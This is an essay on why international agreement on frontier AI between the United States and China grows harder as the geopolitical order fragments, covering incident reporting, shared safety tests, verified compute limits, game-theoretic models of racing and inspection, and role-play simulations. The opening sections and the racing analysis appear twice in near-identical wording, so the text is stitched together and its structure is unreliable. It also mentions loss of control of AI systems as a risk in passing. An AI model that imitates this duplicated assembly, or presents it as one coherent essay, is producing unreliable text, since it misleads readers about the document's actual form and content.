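# Why international agreement on frontier AI is harder as the geopolitical order fragments

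## What countries would have to agree on, and what a fragmenting order is

Frontier AI usually means the most capable general-purpose AI systems at a given time, and those that companies are training to surpass them. A single general-purpose model can write software, answer medical questions and plan a journey. As models improve, a system that was at the frontier two years ago may be ordinary now. For that reason, *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (2026), from a World Internet Conference working group whose leaders work in Beijing and Cambridge, defines frontier AI by what systems can do and sets no fixed size. Many proposals for making these systems safe need several countries, above all the United States and China, to accept common rules. Governments have to seek those rules while rivalry between them grows and the institutions they share weaken, and people who study AI governance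 disagree about whether agreement is still achievable.

Some of the risks from frontier AI would need international rules even in a friendlier world. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) sorts the risks into malicious use, malfunctions and systemic risks. Misuse crosses borders because models do. A handful of countries develop the advanced systems, but *Envisioning a Global Regime Complex to Govern Artificial Intelligence* (Carnegie Endowment, 2024) observes that access to many of them is hard to keep inside a border. Open-weight models are the hardest to contain, because anyone can download and run their trained parameters and the developer cannot recall them. The *Safety Report* also cites AI companies' own security analyses, which indicate that groups with ties to governments already use AI tools in cyber operations. The gravest malfunction is loss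 of control, in which people can no longer correct or stop a system, and its effects would not stay in the country that built it. Governments can deal with many of AI's harms, such as biased hiring tools, by themselves. The case for international agreement is strongest where a country can be careful and still be harmed by another's carelessness.

### Four levels of agreement

The least demanding agreement is for governments to tell each other about incidents, such as a dangerous failure or a new kind of AI-assisted attack. Each government would need to require companies to report incidents, and would need an office to receive the reports and a foreign counterpart to call. *The Coordination Gap in Frontier AI Safety Policies* (Mengesha, 2026) points to two models that already work. The International Health Regulations oblige states to pass on warnings within a set time, and the International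 Atomic Energy Agency has standard classes of nuclear incident, so officials don't have to argue about terms during an emergency. A state gives up little by sharing this information, although a report may expose a weakness before anyone has repaired it. Even so, few states are ready. The World Internet Conference group assessed 24 countries on public information up to August 2026 and found that only about a quarter had relatively stable arrangements for reporting incidents, and fewer than 30 per cent had them for notifying other countries and holding joint exercises.

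Common safety tests would require more from governments, which would have to examine models for the same dangerous capabilities by comparable methods and accept each other's results. That takes technical staff and access to the companies' models. Fewer than 40 per cent of the same 24 countries had stable arrangements for red-teaming, the deliberate attempt to make a model misbehave. Several national institutes have nonetheless formed a network and tested models jointly. The obstacles between friendly governments are mostly staff and method. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, describe a harder problem between rivals. One government has to know that the model it tested is the model the other side actually runs, and the other side has to allow the test without exposing the model to theft. A sealed area on the chip that runs only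 code both sides have approved would help, but they doubt that existing chips could withstand attacks by a well-funded state.

Verified limits on training usually apply to compute, the specialised chips and data centres that developers use to train and run AI. Compute is attractive to regulators because it is physical. An algorithm can be sent by email, but a large training run needs thousands of expensive chips from a few suppliers. Verification means checking that a party is keeping to an agreement, rather than taking its word for it. In the simplest form, inspectors visit data centres, count the chips and install cameras to check that none are removed. Scher and Thiergart judged that such inspections could start immediately if states allowed them, but that most other methods, such as chips that prove their own location, needed years of development.

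The most detailed draft of such limits comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit whose staff think that superintelligence, AI substantially smarter than people at every cognitive task, would plausibly cause human extinction. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposes a treaty that would forbid any training run above 10<sup>24</sup> arithmetic operations and require approval and monitoring for runs between 10<sup>22</sup> and 10<sup>24</sup>. The Chinese model DeepSeek-R1, already public in 2025, took about four times as many operations as the ban would allow. Nobody could keep more than 16 leading chips together outside a monitored site, and 16 such chips cost about $500,000 in 2025. States would have to find the chips they already have, track new ones and admit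 inspectors, which for most governments would mean allowing foreign officials into private data centres indefinitely.

A joint halt has to restrict more than compute, because developers get more out of the same compute as algorithms and data improve (Finke, 2026, *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*). Scher, Abecassis and colleagues would therefore also ban research that advances towards superintelligence or would undermine the checks, and they would rely on interviews and whistleblowers to police the ban. A halt also has to cover every country able to carry on alone. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues estimate that the nearest Chinese company might catch up around six months into an American pause, and that a US–China halt without wider enforcement would last perhaps a couple of years before the next country caught up. Gan (2026), in *Agreements Have a Clock*, models a follower that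 starts six months behind and takes 12 months to catch a leader that has stopped, because most of the follower's progress comes from copying the leader. The 12 months are an input taken from a scenario, and nobody has measured them.

States would also want to know how they could leave. Finke proposes four months' notice of withdrawal, because the fastest a frontier data centre has been built so far is about four months, and the signatories would need that long to stay ahead of a newcomer. A coordinated slowdown, in which leading developers in several countries slow or pause on the same conditions, is a looser arrangement than the halt but raises most of the same difficulties.

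### Why each side is tempted to race

Suppose two governments each decide whether to restrain their frontier developers or let them race, and neither can see the other's choice in time. The payoffs below are illustrative, and the American payoff is listed first.

| | China restrains | China races |
|---|---|---|
| **United States restrains** | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
| **United States races** | 4, 0 | 1, 1 |

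If China holds back, the United States gets a payoff of 3 by holding back too and 4 by racing. If China races, the United States gets 0 by holding back and 1 by racing. Racing is better for the United States either way, and China's payoffs are the same. In this situation, which theorists call a prisoner's dilemma, both countries race and get 1 each, when both could have had 3.

An agreement changes the result only if cheating is detected. Let *p* be the chance that the other side discovers a secret advance early enough to resume racing, which returns both sides to a payoff of 1. The expected payoff from cheating is then *p* × 1 + (1 − *p*) × 4, or 4 − 3*p*. Honest restraint yields 3, so cheating is the better choice only while *p* is below one third. If the rivalry intensifies and getting ahead alone is worth 7 instead of 4, the expected payoff from cheating becomes 7 − 6*p*, and inspectors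 have to catch it in time in two cases out of three to deter it.

Gan's model develops this bargain further. Monitoring costs money, and compute keeps growing during a pause, so the time available to respond to a breach shrinks each month. Two powers can sustain the pause as long as the monitoring needed to deter a secret advance costs no more than either gains by cooperating. In Gan's main example, that holds for about 19 months. If monitoring costs twice as much, the pause fails from the start. The inputs are assumptions, so I would put little weight on the exact number of months, but the finding that a pause depends on the cost of monitoring doesn't rely on those numbers.

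## What countries would have to agree on, and what a fragmenting order is

Frontier AI usually means the most capable general-purpose AI systems at a given time, and those that companies are training to surpass them. A general-purpose system can do many kinds of work, such as writing software, answering medical questions and planning a journey. As models improve, a system that was at the frontier two years ago may now be ordinary. For that reason, the World Internet Conference's *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (2026), produced by a working group whose leaders work in Beijing and Cambridge, defines frontier AI by what systems can do and sets no fixed size. Many proposals for making these systems safe need several countries, above all the United States and China, to accept common rules. Governments have to seek those rules while rivalry between them grows and the institutions they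 share weaken, and people who study AI governance disagree about whether agreement is still possible.

Some of the risks would need international rules even in a friendlier world. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) sorts AI's risks into malicious use, malfunctions and systemic risks. Misuse can cross borders because, although only a handful of countries develop the advanced systems, access to many of them cannot easily be kept inside a border, as the Carnegie Endowment's *Envisioning a Global Regime Complex to Govern Artificial Intelligence* (2024) observes. The extreme case is an open-weight model, whose trained parameters anyone can download and run, because its developer cannot recall it. The safety report also cites AI companies' own security analyses, which indicate that groups with ties to governments already use AI tools in cyber operations.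 The gravest malfunction is loss of control, in which people can no longer correct or stop a system, and its effects would not stay in the country that built the system. Many of AI's harms are domestic, and a government can deal with a biased hiring tool by itself. The case for international agreement is strongest where a country's own precautions cannot protect it from risks created elsewhere.

### Four levels of agreement

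The least demanding agreement is for governments to tell each other about incidents, such as a dangerous failure or a new kind of AI-assisted attack. To do this, a government must require companies to report incidents, and it needs an office to receive the reports and a foreign counterpart to call. Mengesha (2026), in *The Coordination Gap in Frontier AI Safety Policies*, points to two models from other fields: the International Health Regulations, which oblige states to pass on warnings within a set time, and the International Atomic Energy Agency's standard classes of nuclear incident, which keep officials from having to argue over terms during an emergency. States give up little by sharing this information, although a report may expose a weakness before anyone has fixed it. Still, few states are ready to do so. The World Internet Conference group assessed 24 countries using public information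 up to August 2026 and found that only about a quarter had relatively stable arrangements for reporting incidents. Fewer than 30 per cent had such arrangements for notifying other countries and holding joint exercises.

Common safety tests would require more of governments, which would have to examine models for the same dangerous capabilities by comparable methods and accept each other's results. That takes technical staff and access to the companies' models. Fewer than 40 per cent of the same 24 countries had stable arrangements for red-teaming, the deliberate attempt to make a model misbehave. Several national institutes have nonetheless formed a network and tested models jointly. The obstacles between friendly countries are mostly staff and method. Rivals face a harder problem, which Scher and Thiergart (2024) set out in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*.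 Each government must be able to confirm that the model it tested is the one the other side actually runs, and the other side must be able to allow the test without exposing the model to theft. A sealed area on the chip that runs only code both sides have approved would help, but Scher and Thiergart warn that existing chips may not withstand attacks by a well-funded state.

Verified limits on training reach into the AI industry itself, usually by restricting compute, the specialised chips and data centres that developers use to train and run AI. Compute is attractive to regulators because it is physical. A frontier training run needs thousands of expensive chips from a narrow supply chain, whereas an algorithm can be sent by email. Verification means checking that a party is keeping an agreement without relying on its word. In the simplest form, inspectors visit data centres, count the chips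 and install cameras to make sure that none leave. Scher and Thiergart judged that such inspections could start immediately if states allowed them, but that most other methods needed years of development.

A detailed draft of such limits comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit whose researchers think that superintelligence, AI substantially smarter than people at every cognitive task, would plausibly cause human extinction. Its draft treaty, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), would forbid any training run above 10²⁴ arithmetic operations and require approval and monitoring for runs between 10²² and 10²⁴. Training the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 took about four times the upper figure, so the ban would start below the level of models that were already public in 2025.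 States would have to find the chips they already have, track new ones and admit inspectors, which in practice would put foreign officials inside private data centres. Nobody could keep more than 16 leading chips together outside a monitored site, and 16 such chips cost about $500,000 in 2025.

A joint halt requires more than a limit on compute, because better algorithms and data let developers keep making progress with the same compute, as Finke (2026) points out in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*. Scher and colleagues therefore propose also banning research that advances towards superintelligence or would undermine the checks, and they rely partly on interviews and whistleblowers to police the ban. A halt also has to cover every country able to carry on alone. Scher and colleagues estimate that the nearest Chinese company might catch up around six months into an American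 pause, and that the next country would catch up perhaps a couple of years into a US–China halt without wider enforcement. Catching up takes longer in the model in Gan (2026), *Agreements Have a Clock*, where a follower six months behind needs 12 months to catch a leader that has stopped, because most of the follower's progress comes from copying the leader. The 12 months are an input from a scenario, and nobody has measured them.

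States would also want to know how they could leave. Finke proposes four months' notice of withdrawal, because the fastest construction of a frontier data centre so far took about four months and the signatories would need that long to stay ahead of a newcomer. A looser version of the halt is a coordinated slowdown, in which leading developers in several countries slow or pause under the same conditions. It raises most of the same difficulties.

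### Why each side is tempted to race

Suppose two governments each decide whether to restrain their frontier developers or let them race, and neither can see in time what the other has done. The payoffs below are illustrative, with the American payoff first.

| | China restrains | China races |
|---|---|---|
| **United States restrains** | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
| **United States races** | 4, 0 | 1, 1 |

If China holds back, the United States gets 3 by holding back too and 4 by racing. If China races, the United States gets 0 by holding back and 1 by racing. Racing is better for the United States either way, and the same is true for China, so both race and get 1 each when they could have had 3 each by holding back. Theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma.

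An agreement changes the result only if cheating is detected. Let *p* be the chance that the other side discovers a secret advance early enough to resume racing, which returns both sides to a payoff of 1. Cheating is then worth *p* × 1 + (1 − *p*) × 4, or 4 − 3*p*. Honest restraint is worth 3, so cheating is the better choice only while *p* is below one third. If the rivalry sharpens so that getting ahead alone is worth 7 instead of 4, cheating becomes worth 7 − 6*p*, and inspectors have to catch it in time in at least two cases out of three to remove the advantage.

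Gan solves a fuller version of this bargain, in which monitoring costs money and compute keeps growing during a pause, so the time available to respond to a breach shrinks each month. Two powers can sustain the pause as long as the monitoring needed to deter a secret advance costs no more than either power gains by cooperating. In the main example, that condition holds for about 19 months, but if monitoring costs twice as much, the pause fails from the start. The 19-month figure depends on assumed inputs and deserves little weight, but the sensitivity to monitoring costs follows from the bargain itself.

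The payoffs in the table are also correct only if the winner of a race benefits from winning. If a government expected an unsafe system to ruin its builder as well, its payoff of 4 would fall below 3, and it would no longer be tempted to cheat.

### The four parts of fragmentation

Governments have to bargain over the terms of an agreement, monitor each other's conduct under it and enforce it when someone cheats. Coordination capacity is their ability to do this when they share an interest in it. Fragmentation is a change in the international order in which power spreads across more centres, rivalry becomes more hostile, shared institutions weaken, and economies and technologies separate. These changes often happen together, but they damage coordination capacity in different ways.

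More centres of power make bargaining harder, since each new one has its own conditions for joining. Scher and colleagues give control of their treaty to a council that starts with only the United States and China, because an agreement is easier to adjust when few parties have to consent. If a third country built a frontier laboratory, it would need a seat, and the original two would need its vote. Power over frontier AI is less dispersed than general talk of a multipolar world suggests. Wilkinson, Krasodomski and colleagues (2026) note in *Breaking the deadlock on AI governance*, a paper for the London institute Chatham House, that the United States and China together outspend the rest of the world on AI. Having few players is one of the conditions that favour cooperation between rivals.

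Hostility makes monitoring harder because an inspector from a hostile state looks like a spy. Wilkinson and colleagues write that China cannot accept checks that give third parties access to confidential model weights (a model's trained parameters) and training processes. Even for joint safety research, *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate? (2025)* lists the risks that a project may require one side to disclose sensitive information or may advance the other's strategic capabilities. In the calculation above, hostility therefore both raises the gain from cheating and lowers the chance of catching it.

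Agreements are harder to enforce when institutions weaken, because somebody has to hear and judge accusations of cheating, and the accused has to care about the verdict. The American withdrawals from the World Health Organization and from climate accords are the plainest example, since a state that has watched a great power leave other arrangements will put less trust in that power's promise to stay in a new one. Bargaining also becomes harder. Researchers at the Carnegie Endowment warned in 2024 that where many bodies overlap, a dissatisfied country can turn to the friendliest one or found a rival.

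Economic separation also weakens enforcement. Finke reasons that if signatories cannot switch off each other's AI, they comply mainly to protect their reputations, which matter most where states expect to keep gaining from trade. A country that buys little from one of the new blocs, such as the American-led Pax Silica, a coalition for secure technology supply chains, has less to lose by angering its members. But separation can also make monitoring easier. Export controls, national rules that forbid or license the sale of advanced chips and chipmaking machines abroad, may keep compute in fewer countries, and Scher and Thiergart point out that monitoring then needs the participation of fewer governments.

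### The case that agreement is slipping out of reach

In February 2025, Demis Hassabis, who leads Google's AI laboratory DeepMind, said that rules for AI work only when most nations agree to them and that this was getting harder. "Just look at climate," he told Axios at the AI Action Summit in Paris, where the United States and the United Kingdom refused to sign the communiqué. "There seems to be less cooperation." In his view, the need for rules grows as the world nears artificial general intelligence (AGI), an AI system that matches people across nearly all cognitive tasks. A further dispute is whether declining cooperation is a reason to build such systems sooner or later.

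The comparison with climate is partly right. In both cases everyone benefits from restraint while the burden falls on those who hold back, which is the structure Mengesha finds in AI safety. But every economy emits carbon, whereas two countries do most of the frontier development. Hassabis's "less cooperation" was also one executive's impression of a trend, given at a summit that had just gone badly. He runs one of the laboratories in the race, so he knows the pressure well and has an interest in rules that bind competitors.

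In March 2026, Wilkinson and colleagues judged binding, enforceable coordination on many aspects of AI close to impossible under present conditions, because the two leading powers put national advantage first, other countries want access to the technology more than limits on it, and international bodies cannot compel anyone. They expect rapid progress only once the harm from inaction is too great to ignore, probably after a crisis such as a financial collapse or the loss of control over an AI system. Their precedents include the Chernobyl disaster of 1986, which led to international conventions on nuclear safety, and the financial crisis of 2007–08, which led to new banking rules. They advise drafting treaty texts now so that they are ready.

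Wilkinson and colleagues' three detailed case studies are all crises, so they cannot show how often rivals reach agreement without one. Part of the problem they describe has little to do with fragmentation. They compare an industry estimate of $527 billion in capital spending by the largest cloud companies in 2026 with the £100 million over two years that Britain gave its AI Safety Institute in 2023. Regulators would be short of staff and machines even if countries got along. Although they use the word "impossible", they accept that limited coordination can work in narrow domains. Their argument applies most strongly to verified training limits and a joint halt, and still allows for incident reports and common tests.

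The main counterevidence is the opening between the United States and China in 2026. In September the two governments agreed to a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" (Berkowitz, 2026, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*). American officials also announced plans for a line to handle AI incidents. However, the leaders' summit ended without a formal AI agreement (Kelly, Mishra and Murphy, 2026, *Before the first AI crisis, Washington and Beijing need a habit of talking*).

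## What theories of cooperation and role-play exercises predict

Whether the dialogue between Washington and Beijing can lead to an agreement depends on conditions that political scientists have studied since the Cold War, mainly through work on trade, money and missiles. A fragmenting order damages some of these conditions more than others. Certain deals could even become easier to reach if there are more centres of power, or if governments expect to deal with each other for less time.

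### Payoffs, repeated dealings and the number of players

In *Explaining Cooperation Under Anarchy*, Oye (1985) argued that whether states keep promises that no higher authority can enforce depends on what each stands to gain or lose, whether they expect to deal with each other again, and how many have to take part.

The prisoner's dilemma is only one possible set of payoffs. Oye also describes a stag hunt, in which hunters surround a stag and each would rather share it than leave to catch a rabbit alone. A hunter leaves only if he fears that the others will. Governments would face a stag hunt if they expected an unsafe AI system to ruin its own builder. Reassuring each side about what the other was doing might then be enough to stop a race. In a deadlock, at least one state prefers an unrestrained contest to joint restraint. If American leaders were confident of winning, they might prefer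 a race, and there would be no agreement for inspectors to protect. Oye repeats another theorist's advice to check for deadlock before asking why two rivals failed to act on a shared interest.

Hostility pushes governments towards deadlock because each values being ahead more, while fear of the technology pushes them towards the stag hunt. Two governments could therefore become more hostile and still find agreement easier, provided both also became much more afraid of the technology.

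Repeated dealings help states cooperate because a state that cheats today may lose cooperation later. This works only if the payoffs stay roughly the same from one round to the next and leaders care about later rounds. Military budgets fit this pattern, since a government can answer a rival's increase the following year. A surprise attack that gives the attacker an advantage does not, because it changes the payoffs in every later round. A regular exchange of AI incident reports resembles the budgets, while a secret race to build a system that would let its owner dictate terms resembles the surprise attack. Fear of later retaliation would do little to prevent such a race.

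A government also has to recognise cheating before it can respond to it. Oye notes that the United States and the Soviet Union disagreed markedly about what violated their détente agreement. AI would produce similar disputes, for instance over a company that stayed under a compute limit but reached the forbidden capability with a better algorithm. Robert Axelrod and Robert Keohane add, in *Achieving Cooperation under Anarchy* (online edition 2011), that the success of responding in kind depends on the institutions in which states negotiate and on the links between issues. Fragmentation weakens both the institutions and the links.

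Cooperation also becomes harder as the number of states grows. If every state has to watch every other, going from two states to five raises the number of relationships to monitor from one to ten. Oye observes that states can respond by shrinking the group, but that a smaller group usually secures smaller gains.

Duncan Snidal identified an opposite effect. Many scholars had argued that states refuse useful deals when a rival would gain more, but Snidal argued in 1991 that this worry fades quickly as the number of states rises. Suppose a deal gives the United States 3 and China 4. If they are the only two powers and the United States cares only about the difference between their gains, the deal is worth −1 to it, so it refuses. If there are also three other powers of similar weight that gain nothing from the deal, the United States gains 3 while its four rivals gain an average of 1, which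 puts it 2 ahead of their average. It may even have to cooperate, because other pairs of states will be making their own deals.

Negotiations among several comparable AI powers would therefore be more awkward, but each country would worry less about others gaining more than it did. Frontier AI is currently concentrated in two countries, which avoid most of the difficulty of negotiating in a large group but worry most about relative gains.

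### Why a long future can delay a deal

Theorists of cooperation usually advised getting states to put more weight on later dealings, which they call lengthening the shadow of the future. *Bargaining, Enforcement, and International Cooperation* (Fearon, 1998) pointed out that states have to choose an agreement before they can enforce it, and that they nearly always prefer different versions. For example, the United States might want limits that preserve its lead, while China might want an end to export controls as one of its conditions.

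Fearon modelled the problem in two stages. In the bargaining stage there are two possible deals, each state prefers a different one, and each waits for the other to give in. Once one of them concedes, they move to a repeated prisoner's dilemma under the chosen deal. A cheat then profits until the other side notices and responds, after which cooperation ends for good. If neither side concedes at once, the expected delay before agreement is

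delay = (*x* − *y*) / (*r* × [1 + *c*₁ + *c*₂ − (*x* − *y*)])

Here *x* and *y* are what a state gets each year from its better and its worse deal, *c*₁ and *c*₂ are what the two states lose each year without an agreement, and *r* is the rate at which they discount the future. Suppose the better deal is worth 0.7 a year, the worse deal is worth 0.3, and each state loses 0.5 a year until they agree. At a discount rate of 10 per cent, the expected delay is two and a half years. If both states become more patient and discount at 5 per cent, the delay doubles to five years, because a state values the better deal more when it expects to enjoy it for longer.

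Once the deal exists, patience makes it easier to enforce. If cheating is worth 1.5 a year while it stays hidden, Fearon's condition for enforcement implies that the less favoured state will comply as long as the other would catch it within about five years at a 10 per cent discount rate, or ten years at 5 per cent. These inputs are illustrative. If the gain from cheating were 6 a year, as might be reasonable for a secret lead in AI, the other state would have to catch it within about 16 months at the 10 per cent rate.

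The size of that gain is disputed. Fearon argues in *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), a collection for the research organisation RAND and the University of Pennsylvania, that AGI is unlikely to let one country destroy another's nuclear arsenal in a single strike. Nobody could rehearse such an attack in the real world, and the defender could use decoys, move its weapons or find other ways to deliver them. If that is right, the loser of an AI race could still deter the winner, and the two would have to go on dealing with each other. Karl Mueller in effect replies, in another chapter, that leaders act on what they believe about AGI. A government that expects a decisive advantage will be just as tempted to cheat if it is mistaken.

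In Fearon's bargaining model, states settle sooner when the gains from cooperating will last only a short time. In a fragmenting order, governments that doubt they will still be partners in ten years therefore have less reason to hold out for perfect terms, but the same doubts make any settlement easier to break. Such governments would probably make quick, modest and fragile deals, but haggle for a long time over a treaty meant to bind them for decades.

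Fearon also explains why the absence of serious talks is hard to interpret. If both sides expect that nobody could enforce an agreement, they have no reason to bargain over its details, even if both would like the result. The lack of talks about a joint halt to frontier training might therefore reflect doubts about inspection rather than a preference for racing. Hard bargaining between governments is a mildly encouraging sign, since they probably think the resulting agreement could hold.

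### Inspections that reveal too much

Inspectors must see enough that the risk of being caught deters cheating. *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (Coe and Vaynman, 2019) adds an upper limit on what they can see. Inspectors who learn enough to detect cheating may also learn where a country's defences are weak, and their government may then do better by attacking or building up its own forces than by keeping the agreement. A deal therefore needs a level of inspection that deters cheating without giving the inspecting government a reason to break the agreement.

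Suppose China could tolerate inspections that catch cheating half the time, but anything more intrusive would expose secrets it must protect. In the simple prisoner's dilemma between the two governments, catching cheating one time in three was enough to deter it, so a deal is possible. If the rivalry sharpens and inspectors have to catch cheating two times in three, no level of inspection satisfies both governments. Hostility probably also reduces how much inspection China will tolerate, which makes agreement harder still.

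Coe and Vaynman conclude that when inspection reveals nothing of value beyond whether a state is complying, a deal is always possible, however strong the temptation to cheat. If inspectors can see a violation at once, the victim is no worse placed to respond than it would have been without an agreement, and until then both sides save the cost of an arms race. Mistrust alone therefore cannot explain why arms control fails, and there must also be some danger in admitting inspectors.

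The danger depends on what states are trying to limit and what else is on the site. Coe and Vaynman compare a ban on producing the material for nuclear bombs with a ban on turning that material into weapons. Production is slow and takes place in a few large plants, while weapons work is small, quick and easy to disguise, so inspectors might have to search many military bases to find it. The danger is also smaller in a country with a free press and privately owned sites, because an inspector learns less that outsiders did not already know. Equal inspection rights could therefore reveal more about China than about the United States, and Beijing might want compensation elsewhere in the deal.

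As evidence, Coe and Vaynman examine Iraq's weapons programmes after the Gulf War, the great powers between the world wars and the superpowers in the Cold War. The arms races in these settings account for almost 40 per cent of the world's military spending over two centuries. This shows that the cases are important, but it does not measure how much of the spending better inspections could have prevented.

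Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe apply the argument to AI in the collection by Kreps and colleagues, and are pessimistic. Civilian and military AI often run on the same underlying model, so checking what a model is for would probably require access to algorithms, training data and plans for its use. Inspectors with that access to a leading model might learn about much of a country's economy and armed forces, whereas inspectors at a nuclear power station learn little about its tanks and aircraft.

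Their case is strongest against rules on how countries use AI, and weaker against limits on the largest training runs. Those runs need big, visible sites, so they are more like producing bomb material, which is hard to hide, than converting it into weapons. Counting chips also reveals less than reading code. Inspecting a data centre could still expose other secrets, and whether engineers can build checks that reveal little beyond what they are meant to verify is a technical question.

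The trade-off is mildest for agreements that need hardly any inspection. Max (2025), in *High vs. Low AGI*, accordingly expects technical cooperation on commercial systems to continue while governments compete over military ones, much as the European Union kept buying Russian gas while relations deteriorated. But most of that pipeline trade collapsed after Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in 2022, so cooperation that survives years of worsening relations may still end if war breaks out.

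### A race in which safety costs speed

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents a small model of how dangerous an uncontrolled race would be, which none of these theories measures. The model treats the number of teams and the level of hostility between them as separate variables.

Each of *n* teams has some capability, drawn at random between 0 and *μ*, and chooses a level of safety *s* between 0 and 1. Its score is its capability minus its safety, so precautions slow it down. The team with the highest score builds the first powerful AI, which works safely with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster. A team values its own safe win at 1, a rival's safe win at 1 − *e*, where *e* is enmity, and a disaster at 0, whoever causes it. At *e* = 0 it does not mind who wins, and at *e* = 1 a rival's safe win is as bad as a disaster.

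Suppose that no team knows anyone's capability, including its own, and that all have chosen the same *s*. Each then wins with probability 1/*n*. If one team cuts its safety by a tiny amount *ε*, its chance of winning rises by *ε*/*μ*. Winning instead of watching a rival win is worth *s* × *e*, so the expected benefit is *εse*/*μ*. The cost is extra risk in the cases where the team would have won anyway, which comes to *ε*/*n*. Teams stop cutting when the two are equal:

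*se*/*μ* = 1/*n*, so *s* = *μ*/(*ne*)

Safety cannot exceed 1, so the formula is capped there. The chance of disaster is whatever remains, 1 − *s*.

In these examples, *μ* is 1. With two teams and an enmity of 0.5, *ne* is 1, both teams take full precautions and the chance of disaster is 0 per cent. With four teams and the same enmity, *ne* is 2, safety falls to a half and the chance of disaster is 50 per cent. If enmity among the four then rises to 1, *ne* is 4, safety falls to a quarter and the chance of disaster is 75 per cent. The table also covers two hostile teams and cases where teams know more, all calculated from Armstrong and colleagues' formulas.

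| Teams | Enmity | Nobody knows any capability | Each team knows its own | All capabilities are public |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| 2 | 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 4 | 0.5 | 50% | 68% | 61% |
| 4 | 1 | 75% | 80% | 80% |

When no team knows any team's capability, including its own, the risk depends only on the product of the number of teams (*n*) and the enmity between them (*e*). Doubling the enmity is therefore as harmful as doubling the number of teams, so a world in which power stays concentrated can become riskier through hostility alone.

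The 0 per cent figure assumes that teams don't know how capable they or their rivals are. In 2013 Armstrong and colleagues thought this described the field fairly well, because people knew what resources they had but not how hard AI would be to build. Developers today constantly measure their own systems and can try out their rivals' public ones, so their situation is nearer to the two right-hand columns, where even two moderately hostile teams face about a 50 per cent chance of disaster.

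Armstrong and colleagues conclude that information can be hazardous, and ignorance is the safest case in every row. But once each team knows its own strength, publishing every team's strength can lower the danger, as it does from 56 to 42 per cent with two teams and an enmity of 0.5. A leader who can see that the runner-up is far behind has room to be careful, whereas one who can't has to guess. Sarah Kreps argues for openness on different grounds in the RAND collection, contending that uncertainty about a rival's progress might lead states to miscalculate and fight. Her argument is about the danger of war, which the race model does not include.

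These numbers rest on several assumptions. The first team to finish takes everything, and only its precautions count. Safety trades against speed one for one. All teams are equally hostile, and they choose once, with no inspections, no agreements and no chance to punish a cheat later. The results also depend heavily on *μ*, since a large *μ* means that skill matters far more than corner-cutting. Raising *μ* from 1 to 4 cuts the chance of disaster from 75 per cent to zero for four fully hostile teams that don't know their own or each other's strength. With *μ* at 4, an enmity of 0.5 and teams that know only their own strength, the chance of disaster is about 3 per cent with four teams and about 5 per cent with two, because with four the winner is less likely to be a weak team that took risks to keep up.

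Nobody has measured *μ* or *e* for real AI developers, so the percentages are not forecasts. The direction of enmity's effect is more reliable, because more enmity raises the risk in all three information cases until it reaches its limit. The effect of the number of developers is less reliable.

### If only two players count

The most important reply to the worry about fragmentation is that only states able to build frontier AI should be counted, and a world with many centres of power can still have just two of them. If those two are the United States and China, the number of parties that matters for bargaining, monitoring and the race model stays at two, however many other governments go their own way. The two could also reach an agreement without a universal treaty, either between themselves or in a small club with a few suppliers of chips and equipment, and other countries could join later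 or stay out.

Cameron (2020), in *What History Can Teach*, argues that the United States and the Soviet Union used arms control partly to contain challenges to their joint dominance, because both feared that such challenges could make conflict between them more likely. Washington and Beijing might come to see the spread of dangerous AI to third parties as a similar threat, in which case fragmentation could give them another reason to cooperate.

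This reply answers only part of the worry. It does not address hostility, which raises the danger in the race model even with two teams and makes inspections harder to accept. On Snidal's argument, each government will also be most troubled by the other's gains when only two are involved. And a bargain between two states lasts only until a third can build what they have agreed not to build, perhaps a couple of years on Scher and colleagues' estimate.

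Counting two competitors also means counting governments, although most developers are companies. In the race model, two American laboratories that fear each other more than any Chinese rival are separate teams. An agreement between Washington and Beijing would make them one team only if Washington could control both. Vaynman and Volpe reject a two-power arrangement partly because private firms may shape how AI spreads as much as states do. They also say that AI is already multipolar, and name the European Union among those with significant capabilities. That point is weaker, because an actor can have significant capabilities and still be far from able to carry on a frontier race alone.

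Vaynman and Volpe propose a somewhat larger group, an "AI cartel" of leading states and companies. Its members would agree on ways to make military AI recognisable, such as embedded digital marks or separate hardware, and would give access to advanced military AI only to those that follow the rules. They expect companies to join because governments are large customers and outsiders could lose markets. The chemical industry supported the Chemical Weapons Convention in part because American firms stood to lose $600 million a year if shut out of regulated trade.

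Vaynman and Volpe argue that this could work only if no member could eliminate the others by reaching AGI first, any secret lead would be short and of limited value, and the rules would not expose companies' secrets. These conditions are demanding, and least likely to hold if AI starts to improve very quickly. The cartel would also regulate the labelling of military systems without limiting the pace of frontier development. Small clubs therefore look most promising for common tests and standards. For a joint halt, members would still need a way to check on each other and some leverage over any outsider that could continue development.

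### What players did in simulated races

Researchers can't vary the number of AI powers in the real world, so some have asked people to act out the race. The largest published record comes from *Intelligence Rising*, a role-playing game that researchers in Cambridge and Oxford began to develop in 2017 and 2018. *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues, 2024) reviews 43 games played between September 2020 and July 2024, totaling almost 200 hours.

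In the standard design, two teams play the American and Chinese governments and two play technology companies. Each turn represents about two years. A team divides its research effort among branches of a fixed technology tree and chooses up to two policy actions, which can be anything from a subsidy to a blockade. Teams may keep their choices secret, and all of them commit before learning what the others have done. A facilitator then decides what happens, using dice and scores for each team's military, cyber and diplomatic power. The race ends with "radically transformative AI", the game's counterpart to AGI. Another dice roll determines whether the system is safe, with odds that depend on the teams' safety work.

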